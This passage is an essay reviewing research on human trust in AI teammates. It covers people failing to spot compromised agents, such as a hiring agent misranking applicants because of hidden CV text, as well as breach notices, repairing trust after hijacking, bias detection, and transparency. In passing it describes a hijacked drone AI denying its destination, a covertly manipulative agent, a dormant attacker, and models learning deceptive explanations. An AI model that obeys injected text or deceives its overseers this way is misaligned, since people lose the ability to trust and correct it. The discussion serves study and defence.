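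Participants mostly treated the bad advice as an ordinary mistake and did not realise that someone had tampered with the chatbot. One thought it was trying to maximise the time before the screen locked and forgetting about security. Another doubted its last few answers but still thought it could be helpful overall. The distinction matters because tampering is a reason to doubt every answer, including the ones that look right, and not just the one that seems mistaken.

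### Why people miss attacks on agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment. They asked 303 people to complete three tasks each with AI agents, such as choosing the best job applicant, writing a medical report or planning a trip. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent by tampering with what it read, what it remembered or the tools it used. The hiring agent, for instance, ranked applicants wrongly because of hidden text in a CV.

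Before starting, 97.0% of the participants reported moderate to high trust in AI to do tasks correctly. About three-quarters said they often checked its output, and a similar share felt confident that they could spot problems. Each person then saw one of three kinds of warning:

- a single notice at the start
- a small reminder beside every answer
- an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious

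Only 24% of people given the single notice spotted it. When asked afterwards, in neutral terms, whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of that group reported something odd or weren't sure, compared with 20.0% of those given the reminder and 25.0% of those given the alert. Only 2.7% of people given the notice and 17.2% of those given the alert could describe what had gone wrong.

The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, about 100 people for each warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. With either set, the difference between the notice and the alert is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious problem is that every task contained an attack, so the experiment cannot show how often people who had just seen an alert would report something odd when the agent was sound. It shows that alerts make people more suspicious, but not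 that they make people better at telling a compromised agent from a sound one.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. Replacing the notice with the alert raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel plan and from 9.3% to 15% for an email assistant. This fits the checking rule, since an alert does not make an answer easier to check.

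People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was well protected, when it was meant to make them look for an attack.

The 85 people who noticed something odd had started with slightly lower trust in AI than the other 218 (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). Li and colleagues interpret this as the benefit of a sceptical "security mindset". But when they split people by starting trust, the lower and higher groups noticed attacks about equally often (8.2% and 8.3%), so starting trust is a weak predictor at best. Trust during the task was more closely related to noticing attacks. People with low trust noticed 23.2% of them and people with high trust 7.0%, but seeing something suspicious would itself have lowered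 trust.

The paper also describes an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise are easier to deceive. With the single notice, 6.8% of the experts and 9.6% of the others noticed a problem. The two groups had 69 and 114 people, so a gap that small could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise did not protect people much.

### Protected, vulnerable or breached

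People can learn that an AI is well protected, that it is vulnerable, or that an attacker has already breached it. If it is well protected, they have reason to worry less about attacks, but not about ordinary mistakes. If it is vulnerable, they have reason to watch for signs of an attack, and if it has been breached, they have reason to stop relying on anything the attacker could have changed.

None of the experiments described above compared people who saw a security label or certificate with people who saw none. The closest evidence comes from the study by Li and colleagues, in which alerts reassured people. If a certificate has the same effect, people may check an AI's answers less. A certificate also describes the system as it was tested, and the agent may since have gained new tools or access to new data.

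Telling people about an AI's weaknesses may help if it happens in training. Each of the 30 crews in the follow-up drone study received training to improve coordination, training to calibrate trust, or control training. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports that training that emphasised the AI's shortcomings appeared to make people's expectations more accurate and to maintain their trust. This fits the experiments on known faults that Lee and See report. The training covered the AI's limitations in general, so a specific lesson about hijacking might have a different effect.

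An experiment on manipulation comes closest to testing a breach notice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive to influence them. Some saw disclosures of its manipulative tactics, and their beliefs shifted less in the direction the incentive favoured. Even after the researchers told everyone about the incentive, people who had seen the disclosures rated the agent's advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than the others did. The disclosures most affected people's belief that the agent was acting in good faith.

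One possible reason is that a warning during a conversation works better than the same news afterwards. Another is that the people who saw the disclosures had heard the bad news twice. Trust in AI in general also fell, whether or not people had seen the disclosures. A single manipulative agent may therefore lower people's trust in agents that have done nothing wrong. A breach notice could limit this by naming the affected system and giving the date of the attack, so that people know which earlier answers to check again. However, a hijacked agent differs somewhat from this manipulative one, because an honest developer may have built it and people may forgive the developer.

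People also need to judge whether a security alert is real. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance*, point out that operators of unmanned vehicles must intervene at the right moment without relying too heavily on systems that detect attacks. If attackers tampered with 10 of an agent's 10,000 answers, a detector that caught nine of them but also flagged 2% of the sound answers would raise about 209 alerts, of which only nine would be real. Someone who checked every alert would find nothing wrong about 96% of the time and might soon start dismissing alerts. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, every alert accompanied a real attack.

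### Taking a repaired AI back

Research on repairing trust mostly concerns honest mistakes. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) studied civilians and military personnel who searched a house with an AI teammate that gave wrong advice halfway through. The study examined how trust developed when the AI apologised for the mistake or said how uncertain it was.

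An AI's messages, such as apologies, are a poor basis for trusting it after a hijacking. In Schelble's experiment, apologies did not restore trust. An attacker who still controlled the AI could also make it apologise. After an attack, people need to know how the attacker got in and whether anyone independent has confirmed that the route is closed.

Good work after the repair can make the AI seem safer than it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker still has access. If the attacker would cause a visible error in 5% of tasks, then 50 tasks without an error cut that chance to about 2%. But if the attacker is waiting for one important task and causes no errors before then, the chance is still 20% after those 50 tasks. A teammate who judged the AI by its recent record would then put the risk at about a tenth of what it should be.

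The existing experiments provide only indirect evidence of how readily people would accept an AI again after it is repaired, because none had people work with an AI after researchers told them a breach had been fixed. The drone hijacking came at the end of the last mission, so crews never flew with the pilot again. In the driving study, some people rode in the same car again after the ransomware, and general trust in automation ended up no lower than at the start. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, by contrast, the damage to trust persisted after the system's errors stopped.

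Both reactions could be mistaken after a real attack. Drivers who trust a car as much as before may not ask whether anyone has removed the ransomware, while an operator who refuses to use a properly repaired drone loses a good teammate. The operator could bring the drone back by having it search buildings that a human crew is also searching, then compare its results with the crew's without depending on it. The operator would still need the investigators' report before sending the drone anywhere alone.

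## Do people notice an AI's bias, and does it lower their trust?

Bias usually has no starting date, so a teammate may take an AI's biased behaviour for normal because they have never seen it act any other way. Investigators can try to work out which of an AI's answers came before an attack, because an attack begins at a particular moment.

### Where bias comes from and why it stays hidden

The National Academies committee describes several ways that bias gets into a system. Most often, the training data leave out some groups or carry past prejudice. People and software also mislabel data, and a check of ten widely used datasets found that an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong. Designers make subjective choices about the algorithm, and the committee found no accepted standard for evaluating those choices. Users may misinterpret the probabilities that the system produces. A system can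 also become biased when people use it outside the conditions it was trained for. For example, a system trained on one enemy's tactics would give poor advice about another enemy.

Language models learn stereotypes from the internet text they are trained on. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which models preferred résumés with White-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. Few people would think to look for some other biases. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favour résumés that resemble their own writing over those written by humans. This self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. A recruiter who compared results only by gender or ethnic group could miss it.

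Deleting sensitive information such as race from the data may not remove the bias, because a model can pick up the same pattern from a proxy such as a postcode. A model can also influence a decision it doesn't make. *MIRAGE* (2026) discusses models that summarise refugees' claims for the officials who decide them. If a summary leaves out the strongest part of a claim, the official may never know it was there.

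Most people also see too few cases to detect a pattern. Suppose an AI approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of equally creditworthy women. A loan officer who sees its decisions on five men and five women has a 37% chance of seeing at least as many women approved as men, so even an officer looking for bias would often miss it.

### What people conclude from training data

If an AI's bias usually starts in its training data, showing people that data might help them anticipate the bias. Cheng Chen has tested this in several experiments with Penn State colleagues, including S. Shyam Sundar, who co-wrote the theory of transparency as a cue.

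For *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. They varied three things, which made 24 versions in all:

- **Labelling quality.** In a sample of the training images, either every face had the right label or half of them had the wrong one.
- **Who did the labelling.** Participants watched a crowd worker label images, saw a labelling tool that they couldn't use, received an invitation to label some images, or had to label some before they could continue.
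- **Performance.** Some participants saw no results. The others saw the AI's answers for two Black and two White faces. The unbiased version got all four right, while the biased version got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong.

Accurate labels made people rate the training data about 3 points more credible on a 7-point scale, regardless of who had done the labelling. People who found the data credible tended to trust the AI more. The table shows how "cognitive trust", meaning confidence that the AI is competent and reliable, depended on both the data and the results.

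| Results people saw | Trust if data seemed less credible | Trust if data seemed moderately credible | Trust if data seemed very credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Unbiased | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Biased | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Credible data made a large difference to people who had seen no results, but almost none to people who had seen the AI fail on Black faces. Chen and Sundar had considered that a good first impression might protect the AI's reputation, or that bias might disappoint people who had expected better. The results for cognitive trust were closer to the second possibility.

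The pattern was different for affective trust, an emotional bond with the AI, and behavioural trust, a willingness to act on its judgments. People who found the data credible gave higher ratings on both even after seeing the biased results. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* says that emotional connection and desire to use the system did not go down. The paper's analysis shows only that credible data still helped after biased results, which may still have lowered both kinds of trust. Behavioural trust was a questionnaire rating, so it is unknown whether these people would have relied on the AI.

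The experiment cannot separate the effect of bias from the effect of inaccuracy. The biased AI got half of the faces wrong and the unbiased one got none wrong, so people may have lost trust because the AI made mistakes. Testing a third AI that failed on one Black face and one White face would have shown how much of the drop in trust was due to bias.

The AI's bias was less obvious to people than the researchers might have expected. After seeing the AI fail on both Black faces and neither White face, participants rated their agreement that it was racially biased at 4.07 on average, about the middle of the 7-point scale. Some caution was reasonable with only four examples, because an AI that made two mistakes at random would miss both Black faces and neither White face one time in six.

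*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), a later experiment with 597 people, tested signs of diversity instead of accurate labels. Signs of racial diversity, either in the training data or among the people who labelled the data, led participants to expect a fairer algorithm and trust it more. The researchers also wanted to know whether such signs could make people overlook biased performance. Chen and Sundar cite earlier work by Chen in which people who expected an AI to be fair trusted it more even when its results were biased.

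A statement about diversity can therefore raise trust even when the system's results don't justify it. Diverse faces in a dataset don't guarantee that the labels are right or that the algorithm works equally well on everyone. The 2024 experiment also invited some people to give feedback to the AI. This made them feel more in control, which was associated with greater behavioural trust, but it made an unbiased AI less usable for White participants.

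The third study asked whether people could see a problem in the data for themselves. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) covers three experiments with 769 people in total, again with an AI that reads facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes what each one showed:

| Experiment | Training images | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy faces mostly White, sad faces mostly Black | Mostly White |
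| 2 | Some groups missing, such as only White faces in both categories | Mostly White |
| 3 | Five versions: happy White and sad Black, happy Black and sad White, all White, all Black, or no link between race and emotion | Equal numbers of Black and White people |

The researchers asked whether the AI treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people reported no bias after looking at the training data. They began to notice it when they saw the AI misclassify Black people's emotions but classify White people's well. Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than White participants to see bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were all Black.

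The others may still have seen the pattern in the images. Someone might notice that all the sad faces were Black without realising that the AI would learn to associate Black faces with sadness. The question about equal treatment detects only people who did both. Either way, telling people what is in the training data is a poor way to warn them of bias. They would probably learn more from the AI's error rates for each group.

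### Whether explanations reveal bias

An explanation could expose bias by showing that an AI used race or sex in a decision. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 people and a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They trained the model on records used by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system that the news organisation ProPublica had criticised for overestimating Black defendants' risk. They trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce the influence of race.

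Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions and saw one kind of explanation:

- how strongly each feature, such as age or race, affected the model's predictions in general
- how often people with each feature had reoffended in the training data
- which changes to this defendant's details would have changed the prediction
- how many similar defendants in the data had the same outcome

People rated the model trained on the original data as less fair. The last two kinds of explanation, which justify a particular decision, better exposed cases where the prediction would have been different for a defendant of another race. The third kind was the most striking because it stated outright that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been White.

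That statement made the model seem much less fair only to people who already thought it wrong to use race. About a third of participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and they rated the model trained on the original data no less fair than the other model. This pattern became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' prior views to the analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it is plausible because an explanation can show what a model used but not whether using it was acceptable.

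Explanations of single decisions also help people notice bias only if they look at an affected decision. Changing only the person's race would have changed the prediction in 23 of about 1,015 cases. Dodge and his colleagues deliberately chose two of these for each participant. Someone who reviewed 30 cases at random would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations make people's decisions fairer. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time, with help from an AI the researchers had trained to be biased against women. The AI made favourable predictions for three of every five men and two of every five women.

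In some versions, the AI used the applicant's gender directly. In others, it used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. People judged ten applicants, read a notice about bias, and judged ten more. The notice said that the AI had given women favourable predictions at only about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US anti-discrimination rules treat as a warning sign. Some people also saw which universities were associated with women. Some saw charts throughout showing how each feature had affected the AI's prediction.

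| What changed | Bias through gender: did people see unfairness? | Bias through gender: were decisions fairer? | Bias through university: did people see unfairness? | Bias through university: were decisions fairer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More often | Less fair | No change | Less fair |
| Notice of bias, without explanations | No change | No change | No change | No change |
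| Notice of bias and list of universities, without explanations | Not tested | Not tested | More often | No change |
| Notice of bias, for people who already had explanations | No change | No clear change | More often | Fairer |
| Notice and list, for people who already had explanations | Not tested | Not tested | More often | Fairer |

Explanations alone led people to approve fewer women in both versions. When the AI used gender directly, explanations helped people see the unfairness but also made their decisions less fair. Written comments suggest this happened because some people adopted the AI's view of the universities instead of judging for themselves, as people did without explanations. One person wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

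Explanations also made people's predictions more accurate. The researchers had built the bias into the repayment records, so an AI that rated women lower looked more accurate. A bank that checked only accuracy against its historical data would have concluded that the explanations worked.

The notices of bias seem to have mainly undone the harm from explanations. People who had both explanations and notices recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. Everyone received some kind of notice between the two rounds, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or to being asked about fairness. In every version, people working with the AI made fairer decisions than the AI would have made alone.

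### People who copy an AI's bias

People who don't notice an AI's bias can repeat it in their own decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to select three people. Names and membership of student or cultural groups indicated each candidate's race, and the researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality. They compared White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones across 16 occupations.

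Each participant completed one scenario without AI, one with a simulated AI that recommended the groups equally, and two with an AI that favoured one group. In the most extreme version, the AI recommended every White candidate and no others for a high-status job. People chose White and other candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured a group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time, whether or not the AI's preference matched common stereotypes.

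The candidates were about equally good, so people could take the AI's advice without rejecting a clearly better person. The experiment shows that an AI can easily tip a close decision, but not that people would follow it against strong evidence. The harm builds up when many close decisions tip the same way. Even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed its bias, so low trust did not fully protect them.

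The National Academies committee says people are a weak check on an AI partly because they often start from its recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so their judgment isn't independent. In the studies the committee cites, people were 30% to 60% more likely to make an error when the AI's advice was wrong than when they had no advice.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. Vicente and Matute used the same task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which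 60% of the cells were one colour and 40% the other, and right about everything else.

In one of their experiments, people who never had the AI's help misclassified 4% of these samples, while people who had its help and no warning about it misclassified 35%. After the researchers switched the AI off, the second group still got 24% wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. About four in five people in the second group said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, so many evidently copied its bias even though they knew it made mistakes.

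This bias concerned colours, not social groups, but other research has found similar effects. Goyal and her colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the model's help ended. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that repeated interaction with biased AI systems made people more biased in several kinds of judgment.

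### Lower trust, less use and better correction

When people learn that an AI is biased, they may trust it less, use it less or get better at correcting its biased answers. A person can do any one of these without the others.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 of each would repay. A biased AI approves 60 men, including all 50 who would repay, and 40 women, all of whom would repay. It makes 20 mistakes, lending to ten men who won't repay and refusing ten women who would. The table shows what happens when a loan officer follows the AI, when the officer loses trust in it and reverses a random fifth of its decisions, and when the officer learns about the bias and correctly reassesses only the women it refused.

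| What the officer does | Men approved | Women approved | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Reverses a random fifth of its decisions | 56 | 44 | 52 |
| Reviews the women it refused | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Reversing decisions at random narrows the gap between men and women almost as much as the targeted review does, but it more than doubles the mistakes. A fairness score based only on approval rates would be similar for the two officers. In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, described by Goyal and her colleagues, explanations that highlighted sensitive features made an AI seem less fair, and people who thought it less fair overrode it more often. They did so even where this made the outcome less fair, so overriding the AI more often did not mean they were correcting it.

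Changes in reported trust also do not always match what people do. When the AI used gender directly, the interventions in Goyal's experiment mostly did not change trust ratings. Explanations made people less likely to feel that the AI worked well, yet their decisions moved closer to the AI's. When the AI used universities instead, people who had explanations and both notices trusted it less and approved more women. Some people still saw no need to correct it, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

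Vicente and Matute tested whether a short warning before the task would help. The table shows how often people made the AI's typical error. Their first experiment compares both messages with the same uninformed group.

| Message | AI advising: no message | AI advising: message | AI switched off: no message | AI switched off: message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" (experiment 1) | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
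| 80% of the recommendations are correct (experiment 1) | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| AI can be biased and make errors (experiment 2) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| AI can be biased and make errors (experiment 3) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

Warned people did at least slightly better in every comparison, but the size of the benefit varied. The message about errors seemed to help more than the equivalent message about accuracy, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising people, but warned people did 9 points better after it was switched off. That result is borderline on its own, but combined with the 14-point difference in the second experiment, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

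The warnings seem to have helped people correct the AI's errors without making them reject its good advice. Warned and unwarned people did about equally well on the samples that the AI got right. In the third experiment, this better correction came with almost no change in reported trust, as warned people rated their trust in healthcare AI at 6.24 on a scale from 1 to 9 and unwarned people at 6.31. People who had never received the AI's advice gave a lower rating, 5.79. Working with a consistently biased AI may therefore have raised people's trust in AI generally, perhaps because it was right about most samples.

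A general warning does not identify which answers are biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. In their study, 48 people each decided whether to grant prisoners parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers compared each person's accuracy on Black and White prisoners, and on men and women, and concluded that the chart made decisions fairer.

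However, people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Someone working alone made only four decisions about each group, so even an unbiased person would often get three right for one group and two for the other, which is a 25-point gap. These chance gaps shrink as people make more decisions. The last column shows the average gap that chance would produce for someone who is equally accurate on both groups and right 60% of the time, which was the participants' average accuracy.

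| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 26.7 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19.2 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 13.7 points |

Daish and colleagues report that their simulation found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that chance could account for the whole improvement. People also could not have used the chart to tell which recommendations to reject, because the researchers generated the bias scores at random. The AI's advice was right half the time. People agreed with the AI in 56.6% of cases with the chart and 58.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also found the version with the chart harder to use.

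The evidence on the three effects is uneven:

| Information about bias | Reported trust | Use of the AI | Correction of biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased results (Chen and Sundar) | Lower cognitive trust if the data had seemed credible | Not observed | Not tested |
| Notices and list of universities, added to explanations (Goyal and colleagues) | Lower | People rejected more of its predictions that women would repay late | Fairer than before the notices, but no fairer than with neither explanations nor notices |
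| General warning (Vicente and Matute, experiment 3) | Almost unchanged | People followed wrong advice about equally often | Fewer copied errors after the AI was off |
| Chart of ethnic bias (Daish and colleagues) | Not measured | Almost unchanged | No clear benefit |

People can also become better at correcting bias without learning more about the AI. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link race with status, were up to 13% more likely than the others to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, found that human recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than the AI's, and fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. Recruiters who take longer may differ in other ways, but the result suggests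 that giving people time to compare candidates could matter as much as telling them that the AI is biased.

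## Must people understand an AI before they can trust it?

People sensibly trust surgeons, bridges and tap water without understanding them, and some philosophers and engineers think trust in AI can work in much the same way. Participants in the bias experiments often trusted an AI without seeing what was wrong with it, but this doesn't necessarily mean that nobody should trust an AI teammate until they understand it.

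### Why trust without understanding looks like a guess

If an AI advises against prescribing a drug and gives no reasons, a doctor who knows nothing about the system cannot tell whether the advice is good or mistaken. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that clinicians need sufficient reason to believe that an AI is trustworthy, and that opacity undermines that reason. Opacity also affects patients, who have to trust their doctor to interpret the AI responsibly even when the doctor is guessing, and hospitals, which have to trust that the system will not compromise professional standards.

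People who act alongside a machine have a similar problem. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier who drives one truck in a partly unmanned convoy and needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers would have to design the system to answer the soldier's "what if" questions in plain language.

Both arguments show that people need grounds for trust, but they don't have to know how the system works. The soldier needs a reliable prediction, which could come from a thousand test drives. The doctor could rely on a trial in which patients did better when doctors followed the AI. Jacovi and colleagues also consider trust warranted if it comes from a well-designed test. Lee and See point out that trust guides people's reliance on systems too complex for them to understand completely. If people had to understand a system completely before trusting it, they would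 have little use for trust.

### Opaque machines and opaque people

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust does not require transparency. The paper is mainly about military AI, which soldiers may have to use quickly and without outside help. Wood builds on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

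Three of these descriptions could plausibly apply to an opaque weapon system, even if nobody knows how it decides. People can call it capable if it does its job in a wide range of tests, and they can consider it more reliable the more tests it passes. They might even call it ethical if it holds back whenever a target is unclear or civilians are near. But a system can fit some of these descriptions and not others. For example, one that hits every enemy vehicle, even when civilians are nearby, is capable and reliable but not ethical.

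Wood also points out that people trust their colleagues without being able to see into their minds, so seeing inside cannot be necessary for trust. That seems right, but people have other evidence about their colleagues. They can question them, check their references and licences, and count on the threat of dismissal. A colleague's mistakes are also usually ones that another person can imagine making, unlike those of the algorithm that classified a turtle as a gun. The comparison shows that people can have good grounds for trust without looking inside, but not that they have equally good grounds for trusting an AI.

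Wood doubts that explanations can fill this gap, because people benefit from an explanation only if they already trust both the system and the explanation. An AI that explains nothing might earn more trust, since users may take the lack of explanations as an honest sign that they must judge for themselves. If an AI explains everything, some of its explanations will be bad, and Wood thinks a bad explanation could damage trust more than no explanation.

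This goes too far for explanations that people can check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations that contradicted themselves helped people reject wrong answers, so an explanation can be useful to people who don't automatically trust it.

Wood's point is stronger when readers cannot check an explanation, such as a chart of which features influenced an AI's answer. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes criteria for when such explanations are robust, and cites studies in which explanations failed to meet them. The paper leaves it to future experiments to test how closely meeting the criteria correlates with correct results.

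### Handlers instead of users

Wood thinks familiarity is a better basis for trust than transparency, and takes the soldier who handles a combat dog as a model. The handler may know less about why dogs behave as they do than an animal psychologist, but has worked with this dog long enough to sense when something is wrong. Wood wants people who work with opaque AI to be handlers in this sense, and they would be involved much earlier than most users are now:

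- **During training,** handlers would learn what data the AI is trained on, see what mistakes it makes and how developers correct them, and try to trick or "break" it.
- **During a mission,** handlers would decide whether it is safe and lawful to use the AI, and would be responsible for what it does.
- **After a mission,** handlers would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

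With this experience, handlers could act on a gut feeling when there is no time to read an explanation. Wood accepts that explanations might also help people who already know a system well, though the explanations could give a false sense of security.

These handlers would know about the AI's training data, its typical mistakes and the conditions that cause them. By the National Academies committee's definition, that would be a good deal of transparency. They would lack only an explanation of how the AI works internally, so Wood's disagreement with people who demand transparency is smaller than it first appears.

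The comparison with dogs has weaknesses, several of which Wood acknowledges. Familiarity can increase trust without improving predictions. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes that owners are not always as good at predicting the animals' behaviour. Trusting an AI teammate more without predicting its behaviour better could be overtrust. People also learn little from experience if they never find out when the AI was wrong, as Jones and colleagues found when they withheld feedback.

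Machines that run the same software can share the same flaw. Suppose 100 dogs and 100 drones each have a 1% chance of misreading a particular situation. If the dogs make mistakes independently, about one will get it wrong, and almost never more than ten. If the drones all run the same software on the same input, there is a 1% chance that all 100 get it wrong, and otherwise none do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a handler could work with the drones for months without seeing a situation in which they all fail.

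An AI can also change faster than a dog. After a software update or an attack, a handler's instincts would be based on a system that no longer exists. A dog may show fear or frenzy that its handler recognises, but the hijacked pilot in the Arizona drone experiment denied where it was going.

Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites reports of one soldier who wept over a damaged bomb-disposal robot and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Risking soldiers' lives for a machine defeats much of the purpose of having it. Wood suggests moving the same AI between replaceable vehicles, so that handlers can lose a vehicle without losing their partner.

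An army that trains its own AI could involve handlers from the start. Someone using a commercial language model at work could not take part in its training, but their employer could give them time to try to make it fail before they relied on it. Wood reports no experiment on whether handlers would judge an AI better than ordinary users do. The closest evidence comes from the study by Johnson and colleagues, in which training on an AI's shortcomings seemed to help drone crews.

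### What openness can cost

Demands for transparency can also make the information people receive less honest. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that deception, not secrecy, is the real threat to trust. Families and friends trust each other without telling each other everything. People who know that their words will become public may "massage the truth", as employers do when they write bland references. Openness can also produce more information than readers can sort, and O'Neill sees little reason to expect this information to increase trust unless people already trust whoever sorts it.

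She also notes that reported trust in British institutions fell while openness grew. This is weak evidence even by her own account, because she doubts that the polls show what people really trust. People say they distrust hospital consultants and the police, but they still want operations and call the police when they are in trouble. Her argument about what people do when others are watching does not depend on the polls.

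O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, check it, and ask follow-up questions. An AI developer could publish thousands of pages about a model without making this possible. A single page stating who tried to hijack the model, when, and with what result would contain less information, but a user could check more of it. O'Neill wants people to think less about trust and more about trustworthiness. An AI company that followed this advice would fix a known weakness before trying to reassure users about it.

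The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks O'Neill underestimates the harm. Experts often have reasons that outsiders cannot assess. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from its skin tone, movement and eye contact, without being able to set out the argument. If outsiders demand reasons they can understand, Nguyen expects one of three effects:

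- **Deception:** experts decide as before and invent acceptable reasons. This is the effect O'Neill describes.
- **Limitation:** experts rule out anything they cannot justify to outsiders, but use their own judgment to choose among the remaining options.
- **Guidance:** experts start to use the public justification as their own reason for acting.

Nguyen's examples of guidance include the US State Department's ratings of how well countries fight sex trafficking, which counted arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty can prevent trafficking, but it leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a successful policy would look like a failure. Activists who adopted the measure as their goal would pursue convictions rather than reduce poverty.

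Nguyen calls transparency a form of surveillance but accepts that it is sometimes necessary, because experts who work out of sight can be selfish, biased or careless. The argument is about the public judging human experts, so it applies only indirectly to a display that shows a soldier what a drone is doing. But it suggests a risk for people who work with an AI. For example, a hospital might require nurses to write a justification when they overrule an AI, but not when they follow it. An experienced nurse with a sound worry that is hard to put into words would then have a reason to defer to the AI, especially if it always supplies a neat explanation.

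If developers train a model to write explanations that reviewers approve of, it may learn to write plausible explanations whether or not they accurately describe how it works, and so could deceive the reviewers.

### Being able to steer an AI

Information about an AI is of limited use to people who can't act on it. The National Academies committee therefore wants researchers to study directability alongside transparency and explanation. It follows Johnson and Bradshaw in defining directability as the ability to influence what others do and to be influenced by them in turn. The trivia players who could mute an AI had a crude form of this ability.

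The committee gives several reasons for adding directability. People in different parts of an organisation mean different things by transparency, and an explanation has to take account of what the listener already believes. Transparency may also be unnecessary or impossible, as in teams of people and animals. Perhaps most importantly, teammates can disagree about what to do even when both perform well. If an AI acts on information that its human teammate doesn't have, their goals may seem to conflict, and the person may distrust it. An explanation might reveal the disagreement, but the two also need a way to settle it.

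Directability has drawbacks. A person can redirect an AI even when it is right, and an attacker may try to use the same channel to give it orders.

The committee suggests that responsivity, or how well an AI adapts to the person and the situation, may be an even more useful idea for teams. Responsivity does not replace transparency, because the committee thinks people should be able to both observe and direct a responsive AI. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) of Arizona State University develop the idea in a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They argue that in complex work some information will always be missing or uncertain, however well a machine communicates. Too much information can also tire people until they hand over both the work and their sense of responsibility for it.

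They propose five preliminary criteria, given here with invented examples about a search drone:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | The drone has the sensors and time it needs, and warns the operator promptly if it doesn't. |
| Human-centred | It notices that the operator has missed an alert and repeats it. |
| Collaboration | It makes clear which buildings it will search and which it is leaving to people. |
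| Contextualisation | It notices that smoke is spreading and changes its route. |
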